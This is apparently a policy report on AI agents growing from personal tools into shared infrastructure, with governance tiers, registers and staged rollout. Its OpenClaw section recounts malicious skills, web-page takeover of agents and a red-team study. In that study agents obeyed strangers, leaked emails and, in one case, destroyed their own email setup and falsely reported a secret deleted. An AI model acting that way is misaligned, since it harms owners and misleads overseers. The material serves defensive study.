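California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to the most advanced models. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 is meant to prevent accidents, cybercrime and other catastrophic outcomes. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York uses the same revenue figure.

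These larger developers must publish a safety framework, and they must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The California law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Revenue has practical advantages. Companies already calculate it, auditors check it, and regulators don't have to decide what counts as a user. It is also a fair guide to whether a company can afford the work.

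Revenue is a poor guide to how many people depend on an agent. A developer that charges $20 a month reaches $500 million a year with about 2.1 million subscribers. Another could reach the same revenue with 50 corporate customers that each pay $10 million a year. A third could release a model for anyone to download, gain 100 million users and earn nothing from them. Under SB 53, revenue also matters only after a developer has passed the compute threshold, so even a very large company has no duties under the law if its models fall below that threshold.

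### Whose numbers?

The European Commission relies on platforms' own figures to decide whether they have reached 45 million users, Euronews (2025) reported. But in its list of designated services, the Commission reserves the right to assess each provider's counting method, and it made its own determination for the pornography sites Pornhub and Stripchat.

Even when a provider reports honestly, its figure depends on what it counts. LinkedIn reports 45.2 million users who log in, just above the threshold, and another 132.5 million visits from people who don't. The fashion retailer Zalando reports 74.5 million monthly users for its whole retail business but only 26.8 million for content from other sellers, so it is above or below the threshold depending on which figure applies. The Commission designated both companies in 2023.

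WhatsApp's designation is based on 51.7 million users of Channels, a feature for public broadcasts, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). People who use WhatsApp only to message their families don't count, however much they depend on it. OpenAI warns against relying on its own user figure for anything other than DSA compliance.

### Just above and just below

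A single threshold also exaggerates small differences in user numbers. Roblox, a gaming service that the Commission designated on the same day as ChatGPT, has 46.6 million users, and the pornography site XNXX has 45 million. After Stripchat fell below the threshold, the Commission withdrew its designation in May 2025. Its extra duties ended four months later, although its remaining users were as exposed to its failures as before.

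The DSA imposes a set of new duties when a service reaches 45 million users, and it has no higher tier. Under the 1/N rule, the tolerable failure rate would fall by about 4% as a service grew from 44 million users to 46 million, and by 89% as it grew from 45 million to YouTube's 416.6 million.

A company near the threshold may also have a reason to stop growing, or to count its users differently. Suppose that each year the extra duties cost €10 million and each user brings in €2. A service that grew from 44.9 million to 45.1 million users would earn €400,000 more but spend €10 million on the duties. It would have to gain five million users to cover that cost.

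### Assessments and audits

The DSA's duties have counterparts in safety engineering. A risk assessment resembles a hazard analysis, an outside audit provides some independent verification, and an assessment before a major new function is a limited form of change control. But the DSA sets no maximum failure rate and does not require a backup or a way to undo a faulty update. Its list of risks covers the effects a service has on people while it is working. The list does not include an outage that cut off 185.6 million people, although a long outage might affect some of the interests it does include.

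Slaughter and May expects risk assessment to be harder for AI services, which change often through new models and features. A small change could also go unassessed. For instance, the July update behind Microsoft's outage is unlikely to have been seen as a function with a critical effect on society.

Breaching these duties can still lead to large fines. In May 2026 the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risks from illegal products. PPC Land notes that the fine came about two years after Temu's designation, so enforcement can take even longer than designation.

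### The case for a simple number

With a fixed threshold, companies know in advance when they need to prepare, small companies know that they don't, and regulators can act without first proving that a service has harmed someone. Commenting on the Chinese draft, which had the same thresholds as the final rules, Han Kun (2025) observed that it is fairly easy to tell whether a service has reached a given number of users. Whether it has undergone a "major change" or could affect national security is more open to interpretation.

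ChatGPT's designation supports this argument. The Commission could see at once that 120.4 million users exceeded the threshold of 45 million, but it spent ten months on the definition of a search engine. It has now designated 28 services under the DSA, but it does not appear to have designated any model for its reach under Annex XIII of the AI Act, where reach is one of several criteria. The comparison between the two laws is not entirely fair, because the AI Act's rules are newer.

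Virkkunen justified the August designations by the services' "large impact on our citizens and society". The number of users is a reasonable guide to the impact of a search engine or a social network, because most of its influence is on the people who use it. It can be a very poor guide to the impact of an agent. A threshold low enough to include the emergency dispatch agent, which has three users, would also include almost every agent that a small office sets up for itself.

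## How a personal agent becomes shared infrastructure

Most agents that people make for themselves stay small. A few come to support the work of a whole department or company, usually without anyone deciding that they should, so nobody is prompted to check whether their safeguards are still adequate.

In *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, a study of a computer system for worm geneticists, Star and Ruhleder (1996) described how technology becomes infrastructure. They argued that something is infrastructure only in relation to what people do with it. For example, a city's water system is infrastructure to a cook but a problem to work on for a city planner. Newcomers learn to use infrastructure as part of joining a group, and people normally notice it only when it breaks.

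That last point fits an agent that stops better than one that goes wrong, because people can overlook an occasional missed reminder.

### How the nurse's agent could gain dependents

So far, the nurse's agent has spread by copying. It can also gain dependents while there is only one copy and one user.

At first the nurse automates only her own reminders, and the hospital is unlikely to notice. Its inventory lists installed products, but a script of a few dozen lines has no installer, as Canale and Soulis (2026) point out in *Detecting Shadow AI*. Network staff might see an encrypted connection to a model supplier, but not what it is for. Hospitals tend to review software when someone buys it, installs it or asks for a budget, and the nurse did none of these. This hardly matters for reliability, since one nurse's reminders don't justify extra engineering. But if the agent sends records to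 a company that has no contract with the hospital, privacy is a problem from the first patient.

Then a colleague on the next shift asks which doses are due soon. The nurse has the agent write a list for all 30 beds and posts it in the ward's group chat. She is still the only user, but the number of patients who depend on the agent has risen from six to 30. Everyone on the ward, including the manager, can see the list, but they regard it as a helpful message from a nurse, which hospitals don't review.

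Organizations often learn about a tool when someone wants to share it. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed a manager whose staff had been building their own systems for searching documents with a language model. The organization found out only when the staff wanted to share them. The nurse shares only her agent's output, so she never has to ask anyone for help.

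The list doesn't appear on her days off, so she schedules the agent to post it at 6:45 every morning and evening under her login. People no longer read it before it goes out. The hospital's records now show her opening 30 charts on mornings when she is at home asleep. A security team could spot this by comparing the records with the roster, but the system raises no alarm because her account has permission to open those charts. The arrangement is common. In a survey reported in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), 31% of organizations let agents operate under a person's identity and 43% used shared accounts. Most could not clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's.

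Next, a pharmacy technician builds a second agent, which reads the list at seven o'clock and works out which medicines to send up first. Dependency depth has increased too, because an error can determine whether a medicine is on the ward at all. The technician may think the list comes from the hospital's records system, and the nurse may not know that the pharmacy reads it. Only someone who knew both where the list comes from and who reads it would notice the dependence. Change control in either department would miss it, because the nurse's agent has not changed and the pharmacy has only started reading a message.

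Finally, the nurse takes a job at another hospital. If the IT department closes her account, the list stops that evening, with no warning to the pharmacy or anyone else. If a manager persuades IT to keep the account open, the agent keeps running with the access of someone who no longer works there. The IT department's procedure for departing staff covers what the nurse can access but not who relies on her.

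To switch the agent off safely, the hospital would need a list of its dependents, a substitute for each of them, and someone who understands the agent's instructions. For example, one line might tell the agent to ignore any order marked "T", which is how the ward marks test entries. Someone who didn't know that could easily take the line for a mistake and delete it. The FDA faced a similar problem with laboratory-developed tests because so many people already depended on them.

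Throughout all this, the model's supplier has had one customer, whose traffic has grown slightly. A law that counts users would count one.

### How common unregistered agents are

Good figures are scarce, partly because organizations can't count agents they don't know about. Interviews by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at Australia's national science agency are among the better evidence. Between December 2025 and April 2026, they spoke to leaders at 27 companies and public bodies that run energy, water and communications services. All but one of the 27 had "shadow AI", which is AI that staff use without approval, and one interviewee estimated that 80% to 90% of people used it. But nobody reported unapproved agents. Staff were mostly using chatbots to draft documents and look things up.

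A survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found previously unknown agents at 82% of organizations. Nearly two-thirds had had an incident involving agents in the past year, and 61% of those had exposed data, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. Token Security, which sells tools for controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

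The two results are not directly comparable. The Australian operators are heavily regulated, and their leaders could report only what they had noticed. Some also said that administrators could install whatever they liked. The interviews show only that unapproved agents were not yet conspicuous at such organizations in early 2026, not that there were none. The 82% figure comes from a sponsor with an interest in a high number, and it counts organizations with at least one unknown agent, so it doesn't indicate how many agents there are or how many people depend on them.

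People also hide their use of AI. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 global study of 48,000 people, in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. These figures cover all AI, not just agents.

Agents could make the problem grow faster than earlier unapproved software did, because an agent can write scripts and set up further agents. Canale and Soulis model this as

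Xₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ)·Xₜ + ρ·Aₜ

Xₜ is the number of unapproved tools in month t, and δ is the share that the organization retires or people abandon each month. A fraction φ of the tools are agents, and each agent makes σ new tools a month. Aₜ is the number of employees who use unapproved agents, and each of these employees makes ρ tools a month.

Each month, agents add σφ new tools per existing tool, and a share δ of tools disappears. If σφ is smaller than δ, the number of tools levels off. If σφ is larger, the number grows exponentially. Suppose half the tools are agents and each makes a new tool every five months, so that σφ is 0.1. If 5% of tools disappear each month, the total grows by at least 5% a month and doubles within about 14 months. If 15% disappear instead, and every employee makes a tool every two months, the total settles at ten per employee.

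The threshold is useful to know about, but Canale and Soulis acknowledge that nobody has measured σ. The value of σ could be close to zero. The model also leaves out limits such as computing budgets and the number of tasks worth automating.

Agents are hard to find even when an organization looks for them. An agent behaves much like an ordinary script that connects to a website and runs commands, so Canale and Soulis built a detector that also checks whether the website belongs to an AI service. On one test computer, it found all 12 artificial agents in most runs, without mistaking ordinary scripts for agents. But it scans once an hour, and an agent that ran intermittently showed up in only about one scan in three. If the nurse's agent runs for a minute at 6:45 and the detector scans on the hour, no scan will happen while the agent is running.

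### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a much larger example of a personal agent outgrowing its design. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released the first version on 24 November 2025 as a weekend project. It let him control his own computer by sending WhatsApp messages to a language model. After he gave it its present name in late January, 60,000 people starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub within four days, and by 3 March it had more stars than any other software project there (Li, Shu and colleagues, *ASTELD*, 2026).

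Many people star a project as a bookmark and never run it. But by 19 April OpenClaw claimed more than three million users, according to Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026). If each of them used it as much as Steinberger did, the 1/N rule would cut the tolerable rate of failures from a flaw in the shared code to one three-millionth of what it was five months earlier.

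Efforts to prevent failures did not grow nearly as fast. Li and colleagues found that when Steinberger opened the project to other contributors, it had no steering committee, no security response team and no required review of "skills", the add-ons that give an agent new abilities. In February, a security company found that 341 of the 2,857 skills in OpenClaw's marketplace were malicious. Later counts reached 1,184. Some of the malicious skills tricked users into installing software that steals passwords and cryptocurrency.

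Other problems came from assumptions that had been reasonable for one person with a laptop. OpenClaw trusted any connection from the computer it ran on, so a malicious web page in the owner's browser could connect to the agent and take it over. Many people also ran OpenClaw on servers that anyone on the internet could reach. The United Nations University's *From Laptop to Organization* reports 135,000 exposed copies in early 2026. Li and colleagues report more than 500,000 in late March, of which over 15,000 were open to known attacks that would let a stranger run commands. They took their figures from public trackers, so the difference may partly reflect how the copies were counted.

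OpenClaw's approval system was supposed to let the owner check risky commands. According to a Microsoft assessment cited by Li and colleagues, most users told the system to approve every command of a given type. Several flaws also let attackers run a different command from the one the owner had approved.

Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and a new foundation took over the project. Unlike the nurse, he left behind public code and many people who understood it. In March the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw at state agencies and banks. The same month, a public tracker logged nine new security problems in four days. Li and colleagues could not tell whether these problems were related to the change in leadership, since a famous project also attracts more people looking for flaws.

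The 2026 paper *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email* analyzed 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub reports about OpenClaw's security. It found ordinary software weaknesses that became more serious when combined with an agent's memory, tools and passwords, and concluded that no single fix would be enough. People who post about security are not a random sample of users, so the study shows what kinds of problems occur but not how often.

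Version 2.0 followed on 30 August. OpenClaw said in its announcement that members of its own team had started with personal agents, then wanted to share tasks and hand them over, but could not do so without losing what the agent had learned. The new version therefore added shared sessions. The release contained about half of all the code changes the project had ever accepted. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* warns that users who go back to an older version will not see any sessions they created after the upgrade.

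### What changes when a second person joins

OpenClaw's documentation is unusually clear about whom the software is for. In May 2026, OpenClaw described its security guidance as meant for a personal assistant with one trusted user, although it accepted sharing within a company team. By September, OpenClaw's *Security trust model* listed "a mutually trusting team" among the supported uses. It still rules out sharing one installation among people who don't trust each other. Forty nurses on a ward might count as a mutually trusting team, at least until an agency nurse joins them for a single shift, but the hospital group's 6,000 nurses would not.

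A personal agent has one set of permissions, and OpenClaw warns that everyone who can message the agent can use all of them, even if it keeps their conversations separate. Suppose a student nurse is allowed to open only four patients' charts, but the ward's agent can open all 30. The student can ask the agent about the other 26, and the chart system will record a permitted request from the agent's account. This can happen even if the student means no harm or doesn't know the rule exists.

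Memory causes a different problem, because an assistant that remembers what its owner has told it is more useful, but in a group it can repeat one person's secrets to another. A nurse might tell the agent that she is pregnant so that it won't assign her patients who need chemotherapy drugs, and the agent might reveal this when a colleague asks why she never gets those patients. UNU found that OpenClaw's default settings put every conversation into one shared context, so one user's history, files and passwords for other services could become visible to another. A security advisory listed by GitLab describes a similar leak of transcripts between people who share an agent. OpenClaw has settings that limit this, but by default any agent running outside a protected environment can still read every user's transcripts on the same installation. The project does not consider that a vulnerability,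 because it assumes that the users trust each other.

An agent with an email address or a chat account also receives messages from strangers. In early 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave OpenClaw agents their own email accounts and let 20 researchers try to mislead them for two weeks (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026). The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners. One agent gave a list of 124 emails to a researcher who claimed to be in a hurry. Another refused to give out a Social Security number from an email, but when asked for the whole email, it sent it with the number and the owner's bank details included.

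In one case, a researcher told an agent a secret and then asked it to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool to do this, so it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The message was still in the mailbox, and the owner had to set up the agent's email again.

The agents also refused some harmful requests, such as one to send emails with a forged sender. Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures could happen, not to measure how often they do, and they gave the agents unusually broad access. Newer models may be harder to mislead. But a better model would not fix the shared permissions, because the student nurse's question is ordinary and the agent has no way to tell that she should not get an answer.

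### Behavior that nobody promised

People also come to rely on things an agent only happens to do. Software engineers call this Hyrum's law. With enough users, every observable behavior of a system will have somebody who depends on it, whatever its makers promised (Winters, Manshreck and Wright, *Software Engineering at Google*, 2020).

The nurse never told her agent how to sort the handover list. The model happens to put the most urgent doses at the top, so the pharmacy technician's agent treats the first ten lines as urgent. Then the supplier replaces the model, and the new one sorts by bed number. Every line is still correct, and a test of the list would pass, but the pharmacy now sends up the wrong medicines first.

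The chance of this rises quickly with the number of dependents. If each of N dependents has a probability q of relying on a particular quirk, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If q is one in 1,000, the chance that a change causes trouble for at least one person is 0.1% with one dependent, 4% with 40 and 99.8% with 6,000. The first nurse could change almost anything about her agent without upsetting anyone, but at the size of the hospital group, almost any change will cause somebody trouble, even one that fixes a mistake.

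Programmers sometimes prevent this by making a behavior deliberately unpredictable. The programming language Go, for example, varies the order in which it goes through certain collections of data so that nobody relies on a particular order. A language model's output also varies, but often too little to discourage people from relying on it. A list that starts with the urgent doses 99 times in 100 looks dependable. Agents that read other agents' output may handle a new layout better than older programs would, but if the list is now sorted by bed, they can't tell from it that the top lines used to be the urgent ones.

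### Three older cases

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on complex bets on companies' debts. The bank's January 2013 report on the losses describes a new model for estimating how much the office that made the bets could lose in a bad day. One employee had developed the model, and it ran on a series of spreadsheets that staff updated by copying and pasting. One formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which halved the result and probably made the trades look less risky than they were.

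The losses came from the trades, but the error weakened a limit meant to contain them. The case shows that a very large company can depend on a tool that runs on one person's improvised spreadsheets. It is a weaker example of drift without review, because the bank's model reviewers examined the model and approved it on the understanding that staff would automate the spreadsheets, which never happened. Investigators could find the mistake months later because a spreadsheet keeps its formulas. They might not be able to reproduce an agent's mistake if the supplier had since replaced the underlying AI model.

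Left-pad was an 11-line piece of JavaScript that added spaces or other characters to the start of a text. Its author, Azer Koçulu, had published it on npm, a public library of code. On 22 March 2016, after a dispute over the name of another of his packages, he removed everything he had published there. Developers around the world could no longer build their software, often because it used left-pad indirectly, through other packages. Another programmer uploaded a replacement within minutes, but much of the software required the exact version Koçulu had removed. npm restored the original after about two and a half hours and later made it harder to remove packages that others use.

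Left-pad had great breadth but very little depth, since any programmer could have quickly rewritten it and its removal didn't affect programs already running. As with the nurse's agent, its maker could remove it without knowing who would be affected. But npm had a copy and could restore it. Developers could also trace the problem, because npm packages declare which other packages they need. Nobody has a full copy of the nurse's agent, which consists of her instructions, its memory, her login and a model on someone else's servers, and the pharmacy's agent doesn't declare anywhere that it reads the list.

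XZ Utils, a set of programs for compressing files, shows what can happen when a maker looks for a successor. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years as an unpaid hobby. In 2022, people using apparently false identities complained that he was too slow and urged him to accept help. A contributor who called himself Jia Tan gradually took over much of the work, and in February 2024 he released a version with a hidden backdoor. The backdoor could have let an attacker take control of many Linux servers through OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in remotely. OpenSSH was exposed only because some versions of Linux had modified it to work with another component, which loaded XZ.

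Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by chance while investigating why logins took half a second longer than usual. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, before the new version had reached most servers. The security of remote logins had come to depend on a volunteer's compression software without anyone planning it, just as a pharmacy came to depend on a nurse's list.

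The comparison is weaker on how attackers get in and how people catch them. Freund could trace the delay to its source because he could inspect the software on his own machine. An outsider could not inspect an agent running under a nurse's account. But few attackers would spend more than two years gaining control of one ward's handover list. Attacking OpenClaw's users took much less patience, because anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill when the malicious ones appeared.

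## Raising an agent's tier as its use grows

An organization can grade a new agent and regrade it as more people come to depend on it. At least four methods for grading agents appeared in 2026. Besides a method, the organization needs a record of which agents exist, a way to find out who relies on them, and someone with the authority to delay an expansion.

### Twelve dimensions and one rule

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk) on twelve dimensions. On one of them, "blast radius", an agent scores 1 if a failure would affect a single user or a small group, 2 for a team or department, and 3 for a whole enterprise or the public.

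The nurse's original agent might score as follows.

| Dimension | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2 | It sends reminders without asking, but the nurse can step in |
| Decision scope | 1 | It decides only when to send a reminder |
| Temporal coupling | 1 | Each reminder is separate |
| Action authority | 1 | It can read the chart but not change it |
| System reach | 2 | It connects the chart to a phone |
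| Blast radius | 1, 2 or 3 | One nurse, a ward or the whole hospital group |
| Persistence | 2 | It remembers which reminders it has sent that day |
| Reversibility | 1 | The nurse can ignore a wrong reminder |
| Control authority | 1 | It directs no other agents |
| Data sensitivity | 3 | It reads patient records |
| Aggregation risk | 1 | It does not combine records |
| Data egress paths | 2 | Data goes to the phone and to the model's supplier |

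The total is 18 for the first nurse, 19 for the ward and 20 for the hospital group, but the total does not decide the tier. Any single 3 puts an agent in the top tier, and so does full autonomy with a person who can only watch. An agent is in the lowest tier only if it scores 1 on everything. Liu and colleagues chose this rule so that several low scores could not hide one serious risk. (They also calculate an average, but it never changes the tier, because an average of 1.5 or more already requires at least one score above 1.)

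Patient records therefore put the nurse's agent in the top tier from its first day, and growing from six patients to 4,500 doesn't change its tier. Growth would matter more for an agent that reminds cleaners which rooms are due. If it scored no other 3s, it would be in the middle tier when used by one cleaner or one department, and in the top tier when used by the whole group.

Blast radius is a coarse measure. An agent that serves every employee of a 50-person company scores 3, while one that serves a department of 10,000 scores 2. The emergency dispatch agent scores 3 if the scorer counts the public and 1 if the scorer counts only its three users. The reversibility score also misses the main danger of the nurse's agent, which is that a reminder never comes. Nobody can undo the harm from that, whereas a nurse can ignore a wrong reminder.

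The suggested controls for the lowest tier are documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs. The middle tier adds limits on the agent's behavior, an off switch and closer monitoring. The top tier adds outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators and possibly board approval.

Liu and colleagues illustrated their method on seven typical kinds of agent, not on real systems. Four ended up in the top tier, three in the middle and none in the lowest. Under the scoring table, any agent that can fully execute transactions gets a 3 for action authority. The commerce agent makes purchases and payments, but it has a 1 and is in the middle tier, which is hard to reconcile with the table. The researchers acknowledge that different people may score the same agent differently.

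### Impact multiplied by autonomy

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, grade agents at financial institutions with a formula:

R = 0.6 × I × A + 0.4 × T

I is the greatest harm a wrong output could do, from 1 to 10. A is the agent's autonomy, from 1 to 5, and T reflects the number and power of its tools, up to 20. An agent is in the top tier if R is at least 28.5 and in the middle tier if R is at least 15.2. Because T is capped, tools can add at most 8 points to R, so a large number of tools cannot by itself lift an agent out of the lowest tier.

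The nurse's agent might have an I of 5, the paper's benchmark for advice that a person with real authority acts on. Its A might be 4, because nobody reviews routine reminders, and its T might be 3. R is then 13.2, in the lowest tier. If the hospital group raised I to 10 because so many patients could miss a dose at once, R would be 25.2, in the middle tier. But the benchmarks for I describe what an agent can do, and the owner gets no instructions on how to count people.

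The scheme also maps which agents use each other's output. When one agent fails its tests, the system blocks every agent that relies on it, directly or indirectly. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated 17 agents and caused a failure in the one that executes trades. The system blocked the six agents that depended on it and left the other ten running. This confirms that the program follows its rule, but it is not evidence that the rule prevents harm, because the agents were invented, the data was synthetic and the simulation did not run a language model.

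Blocking can also do harm. If the nurse's handover list failed a test, the system would block the pharmacy technician's agent too. That makes sense if the list is wrong, but the pharmacy would then need another way to decide which medicines to send up first.

A more basic limitation is that risk passes only from an agent to those that rely on it. The purchasing agent in the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario would keep its old tier no matter how many other agents came to depend on it. An organization could correct this by giving each agent at least the highest tier of any agent that relies on it. Building codes have a similar rule for when one part of a building supplies power to a part in Category IV.

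### Two schemes based on the harm from a failure

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, propose a register that grades each agent by its autonomy, the reversibility of its actions and its blast radius. Both work at the Federal Reserve but wrote the paper, dated August, in a personal capacity. They calculate

expected harm = P × S × B

P is the probability of a harmful action, which rises with the number of steps an agent takes between human checks. S is the severity, which is lower if someone can undo the action, and B is how far the failure reaches. If B is the number of patients, growth from the first nurse to the hospital group multiplies the expected harm by 750. Expected harm therefore follows the number of people who depend on the agent much more closely than ARC's three steps do. But the paper sets no cutoffs between tiers, and its numbers are all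 illustrative.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents into four tiers by the likely consequences of failure. Health care is in the highest tier and scheduling is in the second lowest, so an agent that schedules medication could arguably be in either. Gaining users would not change its tier. Syed and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested their method in practice.

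### A register of agents and what relies on them

Regrading starts with a register of the organization's agents. A useful entry would give the agent's owner and a deputy, its purpose, model, tools and permissions, the people and systems that rely on it, the fallback, and the date staff last tested that fallback. IMDA recommends that every agent have its own identity, tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department, and that the organization record on whose behalf the agent acts. Tying an agent to a department is safer than tying it to a person alone, because the agent may still be in use after the employee who built it leaves. Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

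Narayanan and Nagaraj propose updating the register automatically. Their system scans agents' configuration files after every change and at regular intervals. It flags any agent that depends on something unregistered, and an agent without a valid entry cannot run. This could work well at a bank that keeps its configuration files in one place. It would miss a script on a nurse's laptop, and it would find the pharmacy's reliance on her list only if the technician had declared it.

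Logs can reveal undeclared dependence if each reader has to sign in. When the nurse's agent posts its list in a group chat, the log shows two messages a day and no readers. If the agent instead put the list on an internal page, with a separate login for every person and program, the hospital could count its readers. A reader that opens the page at exactly seven o'clock every morning is probably a program. The log would still not show the patients, so the owner would have to estimate their number from the beds each reader covers.

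### When to regrade

Most triggers in the published schemes are changes to an agent or its surroundings. Liu and colleagues recommend a new assessment after a change in an agent's capabilities, tools or deployment. Syed and colleagues recommend one after a change of model, tool, policy or environment. Narayanan and Nagaraj's scheme suspends an agent when its supplier changes the model, until the agent passes its tests again. Under that rule, a hospital would have an outage at every model update unless it could postpone the update or switch to a fallback.

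Three more triggers would cover growing dependence:

- **Number of dependents.** The hospital could review an agent whenever this number reached a set limit or had grown tenfold since the last review.
- **Number of systems that call the agent.** The first one matters most, because a program will not notice that a list looks odd, as a nurse might.
- **Loss of the fallback.** The ward might stop printing its medication sheets, or the last nurses who had worked from the chart might leave. Missed doses could then rise even if neither the agent nor the number of patients changed.

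The review needs to finish before the agent reaches the limit. If use doubles every d weeks and a review takes r weeks, the review should start when the number of dependents reaches

limit ÷ 2^(r/d)

If an agent's tier has a limit of 1,000 patients, its use doubles every four weeks and a review takes six weeks, the review has to start at about 350 patients to finish before the agent passes the limit. If the review started at 1,000, the agent would have more than 2,800 patients by the time the reviewers finished.

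An approval can also set a maximum number of dependents, much like an airplane's seat limit. The hospital could enforce this by issuing no new logins once that number is reached. Existing users should keep their access while the review continues, because cutting them off could harm the patients the limit is meant to protect.

### Expanding in stages

Releasing an agent in stages limits how many people a new fault can reach. IMDA suggests starting with trained or experienced users, with more secure tools, or with lower-risk systems. Experienced users may catch more mistakes than later ones, so a hospital shouldn't assume that everyone will do as well as the first group.

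The earlier figures for the nurse's agent show how long each stage should last. With n nurses, the tolerable failure rate was one in 5n, and each nurse receives 50 reminders a day. By the rule of three, before the agent goes from n₁ nurses to n₂, it needs 15n₂ reminders without a miss. This takes

15n₂ ÷ 50n₁ = 0.3 × n₂/n₁ days

Expanding directly from 40 nurses to 6,000 would take 45 days without a missed reminder. Expanding to 500 nurses first would take about four days at each step, because the larger group produces evidence much faster. An agent that misses one reminder in 10,000 is good enough for 500 nurses, but it would miss about nine reminders in the second step. It would then stay at 500 nurses until someone improved it.

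This calculation covers only scattered misses. For a fault that stops every reminder, the size of the first stage matters more. The group's pharmacists can correct 500 missed reminders a day, so they could cope if all reminders failed for ten nurses, but not for a hundred.

The security company CrowdStrike skipped this step with an update that crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024. SRE Weekly, a newsletter for reliability engineers, notes that the company's own analysis confirmed it had not released such files in stages. The newsletter also links to an argument that slow releases have their own problems. For instance, the last group to receive a security fix stays exposed the longest. Staged releases can also miss faults that appear only under unusual conditions, such as the one in Microsoft's July update.

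Software companies often use an error budget, the amount of failure they have agreed to accept, to decide when to expand. According to O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, phased releases and trials on 1% of users free up part of this budget, which lets teams launch faster. For the hospital group, a 1% trial would involve 60 nurses. The 1/N rule allows the group 2,000 missed reminders a year, and it could pause further expansion if most of those had occurred by June.

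### Planned outages

Google's programs use a service called Chubby to coordinate their access to shared resources. It failed so rarely that engineers built other services that could not work without it. When Chubby failed, those services failed too, often in ways that customers noticed. Google therefore began taking Chubby offline on purpose in any quarter when real failures had not pushed its availability below the target. An availability target of 99.99%, for example, allows about 13 minutes of downtime a quarter.

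Google's *Service Level Objectives* gives planned outages as an example of the advice "Don't overachieve". People rely on the performance they actually get, whatever the provider has promised. A planned outage reveals a risky dependency soon after engineers add it, while it is still easy to remove.

A hospital could not switch off medication reminders without warning, but it could hold a drill. On a chosen morning, the agent would not post its list, and the nurse would have a checked copy ready to send by hand. The pharmacy technician would probably phone within minutes, and the hospital would learn that the technician relied on the list, a dependency missing from every register.

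The outage has to last long enough to affect everyone who relies on the agent. Programs use Chubby constantly, so even a short outage affects them. But a program that reads a list once a day, at a random time, has less than a 1% chance of reading it during a 13-minute outage. A drill also reveals only the people who notice that the agent has stopped. It doesn't measure how many would notice one missing dose in 500.

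### What each tier should add

The table below combines these methods into four tiers. The limits are invented, and they suit agents whose failure could delay treatment. For an agent that suggests recipes, the limits could be thousands of times higher.

| Tier | Starts at | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | The first user | An entry in the register, as few permissions as possible, a saved copy of the instructions |
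| Team | More than 10 patients, a second user or another agent that reads the output | A named owner and deputy, an off switch that anyone on duty can use, logs of who and what calls the agent, a printed backup |
| Organization | More than 1,000 patients | A hazard analysis, independent testing, staged release, constant monitoring, a manual fallback that staff practice, a month's notice before withdrawal |
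| Shared infrastructure | More than 100,000 patients or several organizations | A second supplier, tests at full load, outside audits, planned outages, six months' notice before withdrawal |

The first nurse would do only the work in the top row, which might take ten minutes. Her agent would move up to the team tier when she began posting the list for 30 beds, even though she would still be its only user.

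An off switch is useful only if people can act quickly enough after someone uses it. Syed and colleagues would base the permitted delay on the shortest time in which a failure could plausibly cause harm. If a missed insulin dose could harm a patient within an hour, the hospital group would have to reach all 6,000 nurses well within that hour. The nurses would also need to remember how to work without the agent, which is why IMDA recommends training that preserves core skills.

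Some actions need a stricter safeguard than monitoring. In an example from Nagaraj and Lee, an agent has about a 0.6% chance in each episode of an irreversible loss of at least $50,000. The average loss in the worst 1% of episodes is then at least

$50,000 × 0.006/0.01 = $30,000

The company tolerates $2,500. To keep the risk within that limit, reviewers would have to stop more than 90% of these actions. If they cannot stop the action in time, monitoring cannot bring the risk within the limit, and the company has to remove the agent's ability to take the action. The nurse's agent already has a safeguard of this kind, because it has no permission to change the chart.

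Redundancy should cover the systems an agent needs as well as the agent itself. Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues (2017) write in *The Calculus of Service Availability* that a service is only as available as its dependencies allow. If the chart, the model and the messaging system each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all three are working at once about 99.7% of the time, which means more than six hours of downtime a quarter. Removing a dependency can be cheaper than backing it up. According to USENIX, a Google Maps team spent a year removing unneeded dependencies on critical systems to lower the risk of global outages.

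### Which measures limit common-cause failures

A measure that catches scattered mistakes may do little when every copy of an agent fails at once.

| Measure | One missed reminder | A faulty update | The supplier withdraws the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second copy of the same agent | Little help | No help if both copies get the update | No help |
| Second agent on another supplier's model | Some help, but the models may share errors | Helps if the agents update separately | Helps |
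| Staged release | Little help | Limits how many patients it affects | No help |
| Monitor that compares reminders with doses due | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it |
| Practiced manual fallback | Helps if someone notices the miss | Helps, within the limits of staff time | Helps |

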